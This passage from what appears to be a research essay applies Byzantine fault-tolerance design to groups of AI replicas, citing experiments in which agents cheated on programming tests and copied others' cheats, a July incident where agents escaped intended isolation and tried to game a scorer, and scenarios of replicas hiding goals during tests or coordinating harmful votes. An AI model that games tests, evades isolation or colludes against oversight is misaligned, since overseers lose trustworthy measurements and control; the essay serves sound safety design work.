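These rates change how many faults a designer should expect from a group of replicas. Suppose a system has seven replicas that each cheat 7% of the time, and it tolerates two faults. If the replicas act independently, three or more will cheat in about 1% of cases. If they can see each other's accepted work and have a second turn, there is a 40% chance that at least one cheats on the first turn. If the other six then cheat at a rate of 94%, the system will almost certainly exceed its limit of two. The same model can therefore stay well within the fault limit in one system and far exceed it in another.

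Rejecting the cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw them also cheated. In another, a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance lowered the cheating rate from 96% to 68%.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When planted honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%. The networks then moved to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

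Vaid suggests that the accepted label may work as permission, or that the cheat may show agents a method that works. The labels' clear effect supports the first explanation, and the copying of rejected cheats supports the second. Neither requires a hidden goal. The experiments provide strong evidence against independence but little evidence about malice, since no agent could gain by making the others disagree. They also cover only one kind of cheating, on programming problems, and about 80% of the agents ran one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

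The models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time, so a designer could be 95% confident that it would cheat in fewer than one such case in 28. These results are encouraging for groups of different models, but the ranking may not carry over to other tasks. In a study by Hu and others, cited by Vaid, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

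### Testing a replica that knows it is being tested

Fault models that count fault classes separately require the designer to set limits, such as UpRight's limit on wrong actions or He and Yu's limit on mistaken approvals. The designer can estimate these limits by testing the replicas. *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, for instance, assumes that failures may be highly correlated whenever validators share a model family, a prompt template or a collection of documents, unless test data justify assuming a lower correlation.

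This is sensible for accidental errors. After 3,000 tests without a failure, a designer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. The calculation assumes that the replica behaves the same way in tests as in service, but a replica that hides its goals will behave well whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises 99% of the tests, only the other 30 are evidence of how it behaves in service, and the designer can conclude only that the failure rate there is below one in ten. The designer can't calculate even that limit without knowing how many tests the replica recognised.

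An AI component could plausibly recognise a test. The agents in the July incident knew which benchmark they were working on and used its published description to work out how it would score them.

Small changes in an agent's surroundings can also invalidate an estimate, even if the agent has no hidden goal. In Vaid's experiments, one sentence that explained how the system accepted work raised the number of agents that cheated from 4 of 68 to 30 of 68. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026), four agents played a game that paid best if all of them cooperated. Each agent could read messages only from its two neighbours. All four cooperated in 5% of rounds when the instructions mentioned this restriction, and in every round when the instructions left out both the restriction and the number of players.

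Chu notes that an attacker can plant a harmful instruction weeks before it takes effect, so a replica can pass every test in the meantime.

### Barriers that hold whatever the replica wants

Signatures and trusted counters work whether or not anyone can predict how a replica will behave, so they place the same limits on an AI replica with a hidden goal as on a broken one.

Ordinary software that signs each of a language model's answers and sends everyone the same copy is a barrier of the same kind. The model can then give a wrong answer or none, but it can't equivocate, forge messages or alter the record of its earlier votes. This works only if the model can't reach the signing key or change the software.

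The July incident shows how that condition can fail. OpenAI intended the agents to be isolated, but they shared a service that wasn't designed to keep its users apart. A designer who specifies isolation without enforcing it is still only predicting that the components will stay isolated.

Even real barriers have a coverage below 1, and their coverage may be lower against an AI than against accidents. Unlike a memory error, an agent with hacking skills can look for flaws in the software around it. If every replica has the same barrier, a flaw that one agent finds will let all of them through. Tests of random faults, like the bit flips that Correia and colleagues injected, therefore don't measure how well a barrier would withstand an AI trying to get past it. Measuring that requires people or other AI systems to try to break the barrier.

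### Coordination without a channel

Several intermediate models, including Visigoth and XFT, need fewer replicas because they assume that faults rarely coincide. That assumption suits accidental faults, but an AI with a goal has a reason to make faults coincide. In XFT, it can wait to misbehave until so many correct replicas are out of contact that its own fault puts the system in anarchy.

A designer can cut off communication between the AI replicas, which makes this harder, but copies of the same model may not need to communicate. METR often saw agents immediately understand messages that seemed too short to make sense, and suggests that they may already have shared enough context because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Two copies that receive the same gauge reading and see that a third replica is offline could each conclude that this is the time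 to vote "shut".

Nobody has shown that AI replicas coordinate this way in a voting system, but the designer can't rule it out. Assuming no coordination is therefore at best reasonable for models from different developers that receive nothing from each other, and not for copies of the same model.

### Rewards for a replica with unknown wants

Incentives are the weakest of the four restrictions here, as the agents in the incident illustrate. BAR assumes that a rational node acts in its own interest and doesn't collude. Some of these agents instead ran experiments because the results might help the others, even though the experiments would probably make them fail their own tasks. METR noticed no agents that tried to benefit from the group's work without contributing.

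A penalty designed for selfish nodes may not deter an agent that also cares about other agents. Suppose cheating gives every other agent in a group one point, but the agent that makes it possible loses 100. A selfish agent will refuse, but one that cares about 700 others as much as itself will accept, because the group gains 600 points overall. To set a penalty that deters it, the designer would have to know how much weight the agent gives to the others and whether it regards them as part of the same group.

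To predict a replica's behaviour from its incentives, a designer needs to know what it believes as well as what it wants. The agents in the incident had already found a cheat that would have earned them a passing score, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. Much of what they did next was an attempt to get around this nonexistent check. A designer who knew the real scoring rules, and knew that the agents wanted to pass, would have expected them to submit the cheat and stop.

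### Weakening the assumption only where something enforces it

A designer can choose a middle option between full Byzantine tolerance and trusting the AI. If software prevents the AI from equivocating, the voting rule no longer has to allow for equivocation, but the designer should still assume that the AI will give wrong answers or stop responding at the worst possible time.

He and Yu's three conditions can be adapted to this case by replacing f, their number of Byzantine validators, with s, the number of models that may act on a harmful goal. Only the condition on the overlap between quorums changes. If a model can vote for two conflicting commands, it remains 2q − N > s. If outside software limits each model to one vote, an overlap of a single model is enough, and the condition becomes 2q > N. With one mistaken approval (e = 1) and one model that fails to approve a valid command (u =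 1), the smallest workable groups are:

| Models with a harmful goal (s) | Models needed if they can equivocate | Models needed if software prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 (quorum 4) | 5 (quorum 3) |
| 2 | 9 (quorum 6) | 7 (quorum 4) |
| 3 | 12 (quorum 8) | 9 (quorum 5) |

The numbers in the last column apply only if the barrier holds. If the models can break through it, the designer needs the numbers in the middle column, so an operator who hasn't tested the barrier thoroughly should use the larger group.

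The designer still has to forecast s, and should base the forecast on how many models share an origin. If three developers each supply three models, a harmful goal shared by one developer's models gives s = 3. Nine models are then just enough, provided the software prevents equivocation. Nine copies of one model give s = 9, and no quorum works. Models from different developers may also have similar training data or depend on the same documents, so counting by developer can still underestimate s.

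Vaid's results suggest adding another barrier by having the software withhold all answers until every model has voted. This stops one model's cheat from influencing the others in that vote, but it also stops the models from correcting each other's mistakes through discussion. Released answers could still influence the next vote, so the software should keep them out of what the models read later. Vaid also suggests labeling work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests.

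Different commands can have different quorums. deVadoss and Artzt suggest requiring unanimity for extremely sensitive actions and a majority for routine ones. If opening the gate takes nine votes out of nine, eight harmful models can't open it, but a single one can keep it shut. Requiring unanimity is therefore a good choice only if a shut gate is safe. In deVadoss and Artzt's example of a self-driving car, four modules identify an object as a plastic bag, the fifth identifies it as a person, and the car drives on. If the fifth module is right, requiring unanimity to continue would have saved the person, but it would also cause many unnecessary stops.

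Some limits work without votes. A mechanical stop can restrict how far the gate moves in an hour, and a separate sensor can lock it while anyone is in the channel below. Both hold even if all nine models share a harmful goal. But they cover only the dangers the engineers thought of, and neither would make the models open the gate in a flood.
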